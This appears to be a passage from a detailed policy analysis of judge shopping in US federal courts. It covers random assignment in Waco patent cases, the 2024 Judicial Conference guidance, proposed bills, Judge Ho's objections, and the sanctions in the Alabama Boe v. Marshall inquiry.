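- WH, the best prize available elsewhere, perhaps from suing a different company
- k, the cost of moving to another district, such as hiring local lawyers

The left side is the value of the chance of getting Albright. The right side is the value of the better prize elsewhere, minus the cost of going after it.

Ganglmair and colleagues illustrate this with ω = 1/2, N = 2, μH − μL = 1/8, k = 1/20 and WL = 1. When the case is certain to go to Albright (ρ = 1), the left side is 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/8 = 0.0625. The plaintiff stays as long as 0.5(WH − 1) − 0.05 is no more than 0.0625, so it leaves only if the outside prize exceeds 1.225. With a one-in-ten chance of Albright (ρ = 0.1), the left side falls to 0.00625, and the plaintiff leaves if the outside prize exceeds 1.1125.

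Part of that margin comes from the cost of moving, which would keep the plaintiff in the district up to an outside prize of 1.10 even with no chance of getting Albright. Certainty of getting him raises that threshold by 0.125, or an eighth of the local prize. The increase is proportional to the chance of drawing him, so a one-in-ten chance adds a tenth as much. Under the 25% cap that one bill in Congress proposed, the threshold would be about 1.131. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates from the Waco cases.

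A plaintiff also needs a suit worth bringing at all. If a trial would lose the plaintiff money, the defendant knows that the threat of one is empty and won't pay to settle. The model therefore requires that

ωW − (1−ω)μN − cP ≥ 0

In the example, cP = 1/4, and μ is 1/8 if Albright hears the case and 1/4 if any other judge does. A plaintiff who is certain to get Albright expects to gain 0.125 from a trial. If the chance of getting him is one in ten, μ averages 0.2375 and the expected gain falls to 0.0125, so the suit is barely worth bringing.

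Now suppose the patent is worth more to its owner, so that N = 3. A trial in Waco is still worth 0.0625 if Albright is certain to hear the case, but −0.106 if there is only a one-in-ten chance that he will. Suing elsewhere would be worthwhile only if the outside prize were at least 1.25. An owner whose best outside prize is 1.1 would have sued in Waco before the order but would not sue anywhere after it. The model therefore predicts that random assignment will deter some suits altogether, especially over valuable patents that might not survive a challenge.

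### Who left, and where they went

Most of the patent owners who had sued in Waco before the order stopped suing there. Ganglmair and colleagues report that earlier plaintiffs became 59% less likely to file a new case in a given month. They also report a 67% fall in the number of cases per plaintiff, but that seems too high. The figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the count, where a coefficient of −0.67 normally means a fall of about 49%.

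The patents in later suits fit the model in some respects. They came from smaller families of related patents, averaging 5.3 patents compared with 7.5 before, and owners usually build large families only around valuable inventions. They also had slightly stronger examination records. Most other measures showed no clear difference. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the non-practicing entities that still filed in Waco were larger than before, even though large ones should find it easier to sue elsewhere.

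It is less clear what happened to the missing suits. Ganglmair and colleagues saw no clear rise in other districts and concluded that most of the activity had stopped. But in a footnote in their manuscript, they cite an earlier estimate by Helmers and Love that about two-thirds of the suits filed in the district after Albright's appointment would otherwise have been filed in other districts, and only about a third would not have been filed at all. They suggest in the footnote that the suits missing after the order might divide the same way, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

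Later reporting supports the idea that many plaintiffs moved. According to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026), they went to another federal division in Texas, bringing a large number of cases to one of the country's busiest courts. The filing data in the study end in October 2023, so the study could have missed a gradual move.

### How Albright handled the cases he drew

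Before the order, it was hard to tell whether Albright's cases went differently because of him or because of the plaintiffs who sought him out. Random assignment removed most of that difficulty. Ganglmair and colleagues compared 34 cases randomly assigned to Albright with 164 assigned to other judges. Across 21 characteristics of the parties and patents, they found only one slight difference, in the size of the defendants, which is no more than would be expected by chance.

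| | Albright | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to scheduled claim construction hearing | 343 days (11 cases) | 395 days (24 cases) |
| Average time to scheduled trial | 718 days (11 cases) | 856 days (16 cases) |
| Cases with a motion to pause for the Board's review | 0 of 34 | 3 of 164 |
| Cases with a motion to reject the patent as ineligible | 0 of 34 | 4 of 164 |
| Cases with a motion to transfer | 3 of 34 | 11 of 164 |
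| Cases that settled | 22 of 26 | 131 of 150 |

After adjusting for the month of filing, the researchers estimate that Albright scheduled the claim construction hearing 100 days sooner than his colleagues and the trial 212 days sooner. The size of the trial gap is uncertain because few cases had got as far as a trial date. Ganglmair and colleagues had estimated 162 days in January 2024, when there were only 15 such cases. Both estimates show Albright scheduling trials sooner, which is consistent with his standing order.

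The findings on motions are much weaker. Ganglmair and colleagues report that defendants before Albright were significantly less likely to ask to pause the case or to challenge a patent as ineligible, presumably because they expected him to refuse. But this rests on only three motions to pause and four eligibility motions, all in other judges' cases. If the judge had made no difference, random assignment would still have put all three motions to pause in other judges' cases about 57% of the time, and all four eligibility motions about 47% of the time. Albright may well have been as reluctant to grant these motions as lawyers believed, but there were too few of them to show it.

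Defendants asked for transfers about as often before him as before his colleagues. His cases also settled at about the same rate as theirs. He could still have affected the settlement amounts, but the terms are usually confidential.

### Another judge adopts the same rules

David Counts was the only district judge in Midland-Odessa, another division of the Western District. He was also a former patent litigator, but as a judge he had seen almost no patent cases before July 2022. One week after Garcia's order took effect in Waco, Counts adopted a standing order for patent cases that borrowed heavily from Albright's. Garcia's order didn't apply to Midland-Odessa, so any plaintiff who filed there was certain to get Counts.

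Plaintiffs took some time to respond. Ganglmair and colleagues found no shift from Waco to the district's other divisions by October 2023, but in 2024 Counts's caseload doubled. Non-practicing entities filed 95% of his cases that year, and one law firm, Ramey LLP, represented about three-quarters of those entities. In the first quarter of 2025, Counts had 6% of the country's patent cases and Albright had 2%, according to RPX's *West Texas Judge Climbs the Rankings Using Judge Albright’s Playbook* (2025).

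That is far below the 25% Waco once had, so the order still had a large effect. But it applied to only one courthouse, and plaintiffs could get a known judge with familiar rules at another in the same district. Counts might have been less favorable to them than Albright. By January 2025, Counts had not granted any contested request to transfer a case or to pause one for the Board's review, but RPX thought it was too early to tell how he would approach such requests.

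The district left this route open when Albright announced his departure. *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback* (Scherer, 2026) reported in May that a new assignment order made Midland-Odessa an option for plaintiffs who wanted to be certain which judge they would get.

### Expertise, speed and the cost of crowding

Random assignment also took cases from a judge who knew patent law very well. When Garcia issued his order, Albright had handled 2,524 patent cases, Cardone five and Moses two, according to figures from the analytics company Lex Machina reported in the Southeast Texas Record's *Chief Judge of the Western District of Texas Ends Automatic Assignment*. The law firm Goodwin warned in *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment* (2022) that plaintiffs would lose an experienced judge, settled patent rules and a quick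 trial.

Albright's defenders think his critics confused efficiency with favoritism. Peter Tong, who once clerked for him, told Bloomberg Law that "being fair, fast, and efficient made him a target" for defense lawyers. Other patent lawyers praised his command of the subject and his clear procedures, and IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* (2026) credits him with "a courageous pathway through patent law". Most of this praise comes from people who worked for him or practice patent law, but clear rules and a judge who understands the technology can help both sides.

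Ganglmair and colleagues describe the change as trading a fast expert who may have been biased for slower judges with less specialized knowledge and perhaps less bias. Their data support the claim about speed, at least for scheduled dates. The study did not measure whether Albright decided patent questions more accurately or less fairly than his colleagues, so it can't show whether the trade was worthwhile. The Federal Circuit's rebukes suggest that he often erred on transfers, but a judge can get transfers wrong and still be very good at deciding what a patent covers.

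A court could keep some of the expertise by drawing only from judges who know patent law, but the pool might be too small. With two such judges, each would get half the cases. In the researchers' example, a plaintiff with a 50% chance of getting Albright would stay in the district unless the outside prize exceeded 1.1625, which is about halfway between the thresholds for being certain to get him and having no chance of getting him.

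Albright did not move all of his cases quickly. In September 2025, 129 civil cases in the Western District had been pending for three years or more, and 70% of them were his, according to Bloomberg Law's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* (2026). He also had 446 motions ready for a decision for at least six months, nearly twice as many as any other district judge in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi. Under his standing order, patent cases were supposed to reach trial in about 18 months, so either many of them fell well behind or his other cases did. The influx of patent cases was probably one cause of the backlog, but he also had all of Waco's criminal cases and, from 2025, a large share of Austin's docket.

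These delays affected more than the plaintiffs who sought out Albright. People with ordinary civil disputes in Waco had no other district judge, and the companies that patent owners sued there had not chosen the court. Waco added a second magistrate judge in 2021 to help with the caseload. When Albright left, his unfinished cases went to other judges in the district, including Counts, who by then was the second-busiest patent judge in the country.

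## The 2024 Judicial Conference guidance and the dispute over it

In his year-end report for 2021, Chief Justice John Roberts repeated the senators' worry about Waco, that choosing a division might "enable the plaintiff to select a particular judge". He asked for a study, which the Judicial Conference's Committee on Court Administration and Case Management took on. According to U.S. Courts, the committee concluded that similar problems could arise in bankruptcy and other civil cases. Before the committee had finished, a series of suits filed in single-judge divisions against federal policies turned judge shopping into a national controversy.

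The American Bar Association (2023) also wanted changes, arguing that random assignment avoids the appearance that litigants can "pick their judge". In September 2023 the Brennan Center asked the Conference's rules committee for a binding rule that would randomly assign any suit seeking relief beyond the district to one of that district's judges. The case management committee preferred a milder approach. In its patent report, which went to Congress that October, it concluded that each district's own assignment rules were the best tool and that the districts would benefit from some guidance.

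The Conference announced its policy on 12 March 2024. The press release said that judges in the affected cases "would be assigned through a district-wide random selection process", and some newspapers reported this as a new rule. Three days later, the committee sent the courts the full text, which was noticeably softer.

### What the guidance covers

The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) recommends district-wide assignment for two kinds of lawsuit:

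- suits to bar or mandate the enforcement of a state law throughout the state
- suits to bar or mandate the enforcement of a federal law throughout the country

"Law" includes the rules, policies and orders of government agencies. The committee reasoned that a judge's ties to the local community matter less when a ruling will affect people far outside it.

For civil cases in general, the advice is looser. Courts should avoid practices that make it likely that a particular judge will get a case, unless they determine that the case belongs in a particular place. The committee lists three ways to do this:

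1. Draw from the whole district for every case.
2. Draw from the whole district for certain categories of case.
3. Have the judge in a single-judge division share its cases with judges from other divisions.

Sharing cases is the least disruptive option, but the committee set no maximum for any one judge, so a court could share only a few and believe it had complied.

The committee also anticipated that a plaintiff might file a suit seeking limited relief before a favored judge and ask for nationwide relief later. It suggested that plaintiffs disclose such requests on the cover sheet or in the caption of a later motion. If the request comes within thirty days of filing, or before the case has advanced significantly, the judge should return the case to the clerk for random reassignment across the district. A plaintiff who waits longer might still be able to keep the judge.

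The guidance leaves out criminal cases, which the committee thought raised different issues, and bankruptcy cases, which it was still studying. It briefly confirms that it applies to patent cases, so a court with a single-judge division should avoid sending all its patent suits to one judge. But patent suits don't normally seek to block a law, so the recommendation of district-wide assignment doesn't apply to them. The press release had also assured courts that they could keep sending suits of this kind to single-judge divisions. A court that wanted to keep assigning patent cases as before could therefore find support for doing so.

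Some policy disputes fall outside the main recommendation too. When the Justice Department asked the Fort Worth court to enforce a subpoena against one hospital, it was using federal law against a single target, not seeking to block or compel enforcement nationwide. The policy also refers to declaratory judgments and injunctions but not to vacatur, by which a judge annuls a federal rule. A court that supported the policy would probably apply it to vacatur anyway, but a reluctant court could argue that the policy doesn't cover it.

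### Why the Conference could only recommend

The Conference can't override the statute that lets each district court divide its own cases. The committee's chair, Judge Gregory Van Tatenhove, assured judges in the memo accompanying the guidance (*Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, 2024) that the policies "should not be viewed as impairing a court's authority or discretion".

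A circuit's judicial council has more power than the Judicial Conference, since it can issue orders for the effective administration of justice in its circuit. But the judges in northern Texas agreed on how to assign cases, and a council has little reason to overrule them if its own members see nothing wrong with single-judge divisions.

The judiciary's remaining option was the binding rule that the Brennan Center had requested. Federal rules of procedure go through a long process that gives Congress a chance to reject them. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican in the House, called the idea "an egregious abuse of authority" and threatened to vote against a bill that would have added 66 district judgeships over ten years unless the judiciary gave it up. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* reports that the judiciary dropped the idea and that Roy was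 then inclined to let the bill proceed. The bill passed both chambers, but President Biden vetoed it on 23 December 2024, according to U.S. Courts.

### How the district courts responded

Soon after the announcement, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wrote to the Northern District of Texas urging it to adopt the policy. Its chief judge, David Godbey, replied that the "consensus" among his colleagues was "not to make any change to our case assignment process at this time", according to the Daily Wire's *Schumer Announces Senate Will Consider Legislative Options to End Judge Shopping*. Republican senators had already described the guidance as mere "suggestions".

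Godbey had cited logistical difficulties when Schumer raised the subject a year earlier. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on His New Letters*, Schumer therefore asked how many suits for statewide or nationwide relief the district handled. The number was probably small. Vladeck had counted 46 suits by Texas against the Biden administration, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *One judge, one courthouse* (2024), or about one a month across the whole state. Private groups brought others, but it is hard to believe that assigning these cases district-wide would have overwhelmed the Northern District.

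At the end of 2024 the court moved further from the policy by turning Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo into single-judge divisions. Judge O'Connor has since become the district's chief judge, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). He is one of the judges plaintiffs most often seek out, and any reform there would need the support of the court he now leads.

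The District of Massachusetts, by contrast, adopted the policy in an order of 11 February 2025, CBS News reports. President Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and liberal states and groups were starting to challenge his policies in courts they considered favorable. The order therefore probably restricted liberal plaintiffs more than conservative ones.

No one seems to have published a count of the districts that changed their rules. A count could also mislead, because most districts already assigned judges at random and had little to change. Although the Northern District of Texas is just one of 94 districts, its refusal to change its rules matters because plaintiffs need only one court where they can be sure of the judge.

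### What Congress has proposed

Members of both parties have introduced bills, but none has become law. Some would change how courts assign judges, and others would limit what a judge can order. The differences are clearest when a plaintiff files in Amarillo to block a federal policy.

| Bill | What it would do | The Amarillo plaintiff gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Courts Act, Senate, 2023 | Cap any judge's chance of getting a case at 25%, and require three judges for nationwide relief | A random panel of three | Lapsed in January 2025 |
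| End Judge Shopping Act, Senate, 2024 | Assign suits against laws and policies at random within the district | A random judge of the Northern District | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| SHOP Act, Senate, 2024 | Limit injunctions, and change where patent and bankruptcy cases can go | The same judge, with less power | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| End Judge Shopping Act, House, 2025 | Bar nationwide injunctions from single-judge divisions | The same judge, with less power | In committee since April 2025 |
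| BOASBERG Act, Senate, 2026 | Assign all civil cases at random, but let divisions keep a single judge | The same judge | No reported action since its introduction |

The probability cap comes from the Fair Courts Act, a bill by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Deborah Ross. According to The Lobby News' *Fair Courts Act of 2023* (2023), no case could have more than a 25% chance of going to any particular judge. A court would need at least four judges in every pool to comply, and *Democrats Unveil Another Bill Taking Aim at Judge Shopping Tactics*, from Ross's office, mentions an allowance for districts that have too few. Anyone can check compliance with a cap from the court's published odds, but a cap does not guarantee a varied pool, because four judges with the same views would satisfy it.

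The three-judge requirement revives an older practice. According to *Fair Courts Act Section by Section Summary* (Wyden and Ross, 2023), three-judge panels heard constitutional challenges to state and federal laws until 1976 and still hear redistricting cases. Under the bill, at least one of the three would come from an appeals court, and the losing side could appeal directly to the Supreme Court. Skipping the appeals court would reduce the advantage of filing in the Fifth Circuit, although Wyden conceded that some "circuit shopping" might continue.

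A panel reduces the risk that one unusual judge decides the outcome, but it slightly strengthens whatever view most of the pool holds. Suppose again that one judge in five would block a certain policy. If the court draws three judges independently, the chance that at least two would block it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, about half the chance with a single judge. If three judges in five would block it, the panel raises the chance from 60% to 64.8%.

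Schumer introduced the End Judge Shopping Act in the Senate on 10 April 2024, and it had 43 cosponsors by that August (Congress.wiki, *End Judge Shopping Act*, 2024). The bill would have turned the Conference's main recommendation into law. Its text is somewhat broader than the guidance, since it expressly covers suits to "vacate" or "set aside" a law or rule (U.S. Senate, *End Judge Shopping Act*, 2024).

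The House bill of the same name would instead stop judges in single-judge divisions from issuing nationwide injunctions, without changing how cases are assigned to judges, according to Congress Docket's *End Judge Shopping Act* (2025). The Supreme Court restricted such injunctions in all federal courts two months later, so the bill would now add little.

Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, offered the Stop Helping Outcome Preferences (SHOP) Act as an alternative to Schumer's bill. The text in the Congressional Record combines limits on injunctions with new venue rules for bankruptcy and patent cases. It would not have changed how courts assign judges. Its main effect would therefore have been in the two areas the Conference had addressed least.

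Republican interest in random assignment grew after judges began blocking President Trump's policies. On 28 July 2026, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri introduced the BOASBERG Act, named after James Boasberg, the chief judge in Washington. *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (2026), published by his office, quotes Schmitt calling Boasberg "the poster child for a rogue judge".

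The U.S. Senate's *BOASBERG Act* (2026) looks like the strictest of the bills. It would require random assignment of every civil case, forbid chief judges to assign themselves cases outside the draw, make courts explain any reassignment publicly, and allow sanctions against lawyers who tried to manipulate the draw. But under a clause near the end of the section on district courts, it would not prevent a court from assigning a division's cases "to 1 or more judges", so Amarillo and Wichita Falls could keep assigning cases as they do now. Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reports similar doubts among court observers.

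Another provision would move a case to a new, randomly chosen judge whenever the Supreme Court reversed or suspended the first judge's order. That rule would have moved the mifepristone case from Kacsmaryk to another judge in April 2023. The rule would give a losing party a new judge without any finding that the first one was biased, and it would treat honest and flagrant errors the same way.

### Judge Ho's case against the guidance

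James Ho, a Trump appointee to the Fifth Circuit, was among the first judges to criticize the policy publicly. He set out his objections in an April 2024 speech to lawyers in Midland, itself a single-judge division. The published version, *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed*, begins with the problem of distance. Ho argues that a random draw would change little for people in Dallas or Houston, but that someone in Amarillo would probably get a judge who lives 400 miles away. He compares a single-judge division to a small town with one supermarket, and says nobody would accuse the store of being a monopoly just because it is the only one.

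The comparison works well for people who live in the town, but the mifepristone plaintiffs had come to Amarillo from Tennessee. The guidance singles out suits that reach far beyond the town, so ordinary local disputes could stay with the local judge. It also governs who hears a case, not where, so a Dallas judge could travel to Amarillo. Ho does have a point that an Amarillo resident with a sincere objection to a national policy would lose the near certainty of a local judge. That loss seems modest in cases that depend mostly on legal arguments.

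Ho's second concern is authority, because the Constitution lets Congress create the lower courts and Congress decided that judges should sit in smaller cities. McConnell (2025), in *Single Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions*, goes further and accuses an "unaccountable judicial bureaucracy" of trying to force its preferences on district courts. This is a reasonable complaint about the press release, which made the policy sound mandatory, but the guidance itself leaves the decision to each court and does not abolish any division. Mead, in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, points out that every federal court already uses random assignment by default, so the guidance narrows an exception to an established practice.

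Ho is more persuasive about bankruptcy and patents. He thinks the real danger is forum selling, of the kind critics saw in Waco, and he cites research by the law professor Lynn LoPucki on large corporate bankruptcies. Delaware received 45 of the 79 filed in 2000, and professional fees in those 45 cases came to more than $1 billion. LoPucki argued that some judges approved generous fees because the lawyers who benefited also decided where to file. Ho says the guidance does nothing about either area. This is accurate for bankruptcy but overstated for patents, which the general advice covers. Oddly, the policy began with patent cases, but its firmest recommendation is about something else.

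Ho argued that the critics had chosen the wrong target. He counted how often appeals courts had ordered judges to transfer cases they had wrongly kept, and found at least 28 such orders against one Texas division in patent cases and none against Amarillo. But the Federal Circuit issued nearly all of the patent orders, while a different court, the Fifth Circuit, reviews Amarillo's policy cases. The law also generally allowed the Amarillo plaintiffs to sue there, so a court could correctly deny every transfer request and still have a docket full of cases whose plaintiffs had chosen the judge.

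Ho would prefer to end nationwide injunctions and vacatur for all judges. Until then, he thinks appeals are enough, because higher courts review constitutional rulings afresh but defer to trial judges on matters such as bankruptcy fees. The distinction is sound, but interim orders can do lasting harm before a higher court reviews them, as the Texas policy cases showed.

### Whether the critics are selective

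In much of his speech, Ho accuses the critics of hypocrisy. The Biden Justice Department sued Texas in Austin over a floating border barrier more than 200 miles away, although there was a federal court near the barrier in Del Rio. California's attorney general files certain suits in San Francisco, and Maryland's files in Greenbelt, where every judge was appointed by presidents of one party. Some senior judges in Austin received cases only with their consent, which let them choose their work. Ho doubts that the critics would object to any of this.

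His best example is William Wayne Justice, a liberal judge in the Eastern District of Texas who ordered major reforms of the state's prisons and juvenile justice system. Civil rights lawyers knew they could get him by filing in Tyler. When another judge joined him there, they followed him to Sherman and later to Paris, Texas. Liberal plaintiffs evidently shopped for judges when they could.

The Brennan Center replies by distinguishing forum shopping from judge shopping. It compares the first to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random pool, and the second to a prosecutor placing jurors on the panel. It also argues that liberals shop for judges less often partly because most single-judge divisions now have conservative judges. This explanation is more believable than greater restraint among liberals, and it fits the history of Judge Justice.

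The distinction has limits, because Texas could be nearly certain of getting a Republican appointee even where it could not be sure which judge it would get. Assigning cases randomly across the Northern District would do little to change that, since Republican presidents appointed most of the judges there.

Even if Ho is right about the critics' motives, his examples do not count against the policy. A district-wide draw would have stopped lawyers from following Judge Justice around East Texas, and it would also stop them from choosing Judge Kacsmaryk by filing in Amarillo. The Austin example does show a gap in random assignment, and the best response is to close it.

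### Judge shopping after Trump v. CASA

In June 2025 the Supreme Court did part of what Ho had wanted. In *Trump v. CASA*, which arose from challenges to President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship, the Court held that district judges cannot issue injunctions to protect people outside the case. Robertson (2026), in *Preserving Preliminary Relief*, notes that judges had used such orders against both the Biden and Trump administrations, and worries that the Court may have gone too far in ending them. The decision still allows vacatur and class actions, in which a few plaintiffs can represent a very large group.

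CASA also made the guidance less useful. A state that seeks an injunction protecting only itself is not trying to stop a policy nationwide, so the recommendation to assign cases district-wide does not clearly apply to its suit. The state could still pick its judge and win an order covering millions of residents.

In *The Judicial Conference Moves to Curb Judge-Shopping*, Vladeck expected the 2024 policy to change where some plaintiffs filed and perhaps to reduce the number of nationwide injunctions. The Klermans' study of immigration suits, which found judge shopping only among conservative plaintiffs, also examined the effect of the reforms. According to its abstract on Legal Theory Blog, the "limited evidence now available" suggests that neither the guidance nor CASA has curbed judge shopping or nationwide injunctions.

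The caution is appropriate because the timing makes before-and-after comparisons difficult. The guidance came out ten months before Biden left office, and CASA came five months after Trump returned. After Trump's return, conservative plaintiffs, who had done the judge shopping, had far fewer federal policies to challenge. A drop in their suits would not prove the reforms had worked, and a few later cases would be weak evidence that they had failed.

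The guidance was also never tried in Amarillo or Wichita Falls, because the Northern District did not adopt it. Its failure there shows the weakness of a voluntary policy more than of random assignment, which sharply reduced patent filings when the Western District ordered it for Waco. Plaintiffs in policy cases might react less sharply than patent owners, since they could still choose a favorable district and circuit, but they would no longer know in advance which judge would hear their case.

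The Klermans recommend drawing judges from the whole country for litigation of national importance. A plaintiff would have the same odds of drawing a particular judge in Amarillo as in Boston, which would end forum shopping for trial judges as well as judge shopping. If Congress required this, no single district could opt out. Someone would still have to decide which cases were nationally important. Ho's objection about distance would also be much stronger against a judge from Alaska than against one from Dallas. Congress would also have to settle which appeals court reviewed the ruling, or plaintiffs could still choose that court.

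Iverson (2026), in *Forum Selling as a Threat to the Rule of Law*, proposes a smaller change: make random assignment mandatory and have the circuits oversee the districts' local rules. Judges who receive the cases would then no longer decide how cases are assigned, but the reform's success would depend on the circuit, and the Fifth Circuit includes Judge Ho, who criticized the 2024 guidance.

*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* argues, more pessimistically, that reforms limited to certain courts or types of case will not end judge shopping, because litigants have learned how valuable it is. The only realistic solution may be to give both parties some ability to shop. One possible version, borrowed from arbitration, would let each side strike names from a list. With five judges on the list and two strikes each, the plaintiff could not choose the judge alone, and the defendant could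 exclude the two it feared most.

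## How a random draw is evaded, biased and checked

A court that draws every judge at random still has to decide which judges are in the draw and when to draw again for a case. Most ways around a draw exploit one of those decisions. Lawyers can do this, and so can the judges and clerks who run the draw, sometimes without meaning to.

### From a list of judges to a name

For each new case, the clerk's software starts with the judges eligible to hear that type of case. Each judge has a weight that reflects how much of the court's work they should get. The software removes anyone with a conflict of interest and draws one of the rest at random. A judge's chance of getting the case is their weight divided by the total weight of everyone still in the draw.

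In Dallas, for example, the senior judges' 35% share drops out of the draw for a patent suit, leaving a total weight of 65. If the court spreads that share proportionally, each of the five judges with a 12% share has a 12/65 (18.5%) chance of getting the suit. If one of the five has a conflict, the chance for each of the other four rises to 12/53 (22.6%). The published shares can therefore understate a judge's real odds in a particular type of case, which matters to anyone checking a probability cap.

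The Federal Lawyer's *Forum Shoppers Beware* (2024) puts the chance of drawing Judge Kacsmaryk at 6.25%, or one in sixteen, if the Northern District of Texas assigned cases district-wide. This assumes each judge is equally likely to be drawn. The chief judge could also transfer a case after the draw. Before the draw, someone has to decide which list a case belongs to. When the Judicial Conference issued its guidance, the district's clerk worried about having to work out whether a suit sought to block a law statewide or nationwide before any judge had read it. A plaintiff could influence that decision by wording the complaint carefully.

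Courts also want to share the work evenly, but doing so makes a draw easier to predict. Suppose a clerk has a deck with two cards for each of five judges and sets each card aside once it is drawn. If eight cases pass without Judge A's name appearing, the next two are certain to go to Judge A, and a lawyer who has followed the docket can wait until then to file. Returning the card to the deck after every draw removes the pattern, but some judges will then have much busier months than others.

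### Claiming a connection to an earlier case

Under a related-case rule, a new case skips the draw and goes to the judge already handling a connected case. The rule saves a second judge from having to learn the same facts, but the plaintiff is usually the first to claim a connection, by ticking a box on the cover sheet. If the claim succeeds with probability r, and the case otherwise goes into a draw that selects the preferred judge with probability p, the plaintiff's chance of getting that judge is r + (1−r)p. If p is 11% and the claim has a 50% chance of success, the plaintiff's chance is 55.5%. Related cases kept Judge Albright's share of Waco's patent suits near half long after the random draw began.

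An attempt to use this route in Alabama led to the most thorough federal court investigation of judge shopping in recent years. In April 2022 the state made it a felony to give puberty blockers or hormones to transgender minors, and two teams of lawyers sued within days. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Liles Burke's order in *Boe v. Marshall* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. The lawyers had hoped to avoid Burke, so his view of their motives calls for some caution, but he quotes their sworn testimony at length.

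The first team, which included the National Center for Lesbian Rights and a Birmingham law firm, filed *Ladinsky v. Ivey* in the Northern District of Alabama on 8 April. The case went through three random draws in a week, and no one tried to manipulate them. The first judge recused herself. The second was a magistrate judge, who could decide the case only if all the parties agreed, and they did not. The third was Judge Annemarie Axon. Melody Eagan, one of the Birmingham lawyers, was pleased because Axon was a mother and might sympathize with parents who wanted to make medical decisions for their children.

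The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led the second team, which filed *Walker v. Marshall* in the Middle District on 11 April. The lawyers marked it on the cover sheet as related to *Corbitt v. Taylor*, a dispute over the gender marker on driver's licenses. Judge Myron Thompson had ruled for the transgender plaintiffs in *Corbitt*, which by then was closed and on appeal. The team could find no Middle District test for related cases, and it concluded that *Corbitt* would not qualify under the Northern District's test.

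James Esseks of the ACLU testified that the two cases shared a good deal of science and law, which is plausible. He also testified that he expected Thompson to be a favorable judge. Lawyers on the other team scorned the plan, and one called it a "fantasy".

The plan failed because the Middle District put *Walker* into the draw anyway. Chief Judge Emily Marks got the case, and the clerk's office told the ACLU team to file a motion with her if it wanted Thompson. Requiring a motion is a good safeguard because a judge the plaintiff did not pick must consider the claimed connection before the case can move. Marks proposed transferring *Walker* to the Northern District to join *Ladinsky*, which was filed first, and the team stopped trying to get Thompson.

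### Dismissing a suit and filing it again

*Walker* reached the Northern District on 15 April and drew Burke. Eagan ranked him near the bottom of the district's judges for this case because he had held elected office in Alabama and she thought he was a social conservative. Both teams expected Axon to take both cases because she already had *Ladinsky*, the earlier one. At 4:41 that afternoon, she sent *Ladinsky* to Burke instead, citing only efficiency and judicial economy. She was four days into a criminal trial that she expected to last two weeks, but her order did not mention it. Some of the lawyers suspected that Burke had taken the case for himself.

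Within two hours, both teams dropped their suits. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff do this without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment. The ACLU's team gave up its challenge. The other team filed again on 19 April, this time in the Middle District with new plaintiffs, and drew Judge Austin Huffaker. The next day he passed the case to Burke, the judge the team least wanted, because Burke had presided over the earlier suits. The ACLU's team had relied on the same principle when it tried and failed to get its favorite judge.

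Burke then ruled mostly in its favor. On 13 May he blocked the ban on puberty blockers and hormones. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, vacated his injunction in August 2023, but the injunction stayed in force until January 2024.

Meanwhile, three judges, one from each of Alabama's federal districts, had opened an inquiry called *In re Vague*. They started with 39 lawyers and concluded in October 2023 that 11 of them had "purposefully attempted to circumvent" random assignment. Law Dork's *Alabama federal judges forced LGBTQ advocates into a long, secretive "inquiry"* sharply criticizes their methods. The panel sealed the proceedings, barred the lawyers from discussing parts of them with the press, and demanded privileged documents while insisting that the process was not adversarial. It listed ten kinds of misconduct, one of which was discussing which judges were favorable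 while deciding whether to dismiss and refile. Lawyers routinely discuss judges, and they need to do so to serve their clients well.

The panel handed the matter to Burke, who sanctioned three of the 11 in February 2025:

- Eagan and her colleague Jeffrey Doss received public reprimands for trying in bad faith to manipulate the draw. Burke removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not suspend them.
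- Carl Charles, of the ACLU's team, received a public reprimand and a $5,000 penalty for misleading the panel. He had called Thompson's chambers on the morning after *Walker* was filed and then denied it under oath four times before admitting it. Burke referred him to federal prosecutors.

Burke sanctioned two of the three lawyers for trying to get a friendlier judge, and sanctioned Charles for what Charles told the panel. ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'* incorrectly gives the first reason for all three. Charles was indicted that August for making a false statement and pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Indicted for False Statement in Judge Shopping Probe* (2025)). Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026) reports that a court had dismissed the charge by June 2026. The order is sealed,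 so the reason is not public.

All three lawyers appealed the sanctions to the Eleventh Circuit, with support from seven law professors. Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* lists filings up to 30 January 2026 but no ruling.

### Does the motive for a dismissal matter?

The main question in the appeal is whether a lawyer can be punished for using a right that Rule 41 plainly grants. Eagan and Doss treat the right as absolute, and the law professors argue that federal law does not forbid judge shopping. Burke replies that a right to end a case does not include a right to manipulate the next assignment. He relies on *In re BellSouth*, a 2003 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit called any "contrivance to interfere with the judicial assignment process" a threat to the administration of justice. He also argues that judge shopping violates the statute under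 which courts divide their cases. This argument seems weak, since the statute addresses how courts organize their work and does not mention litigants.

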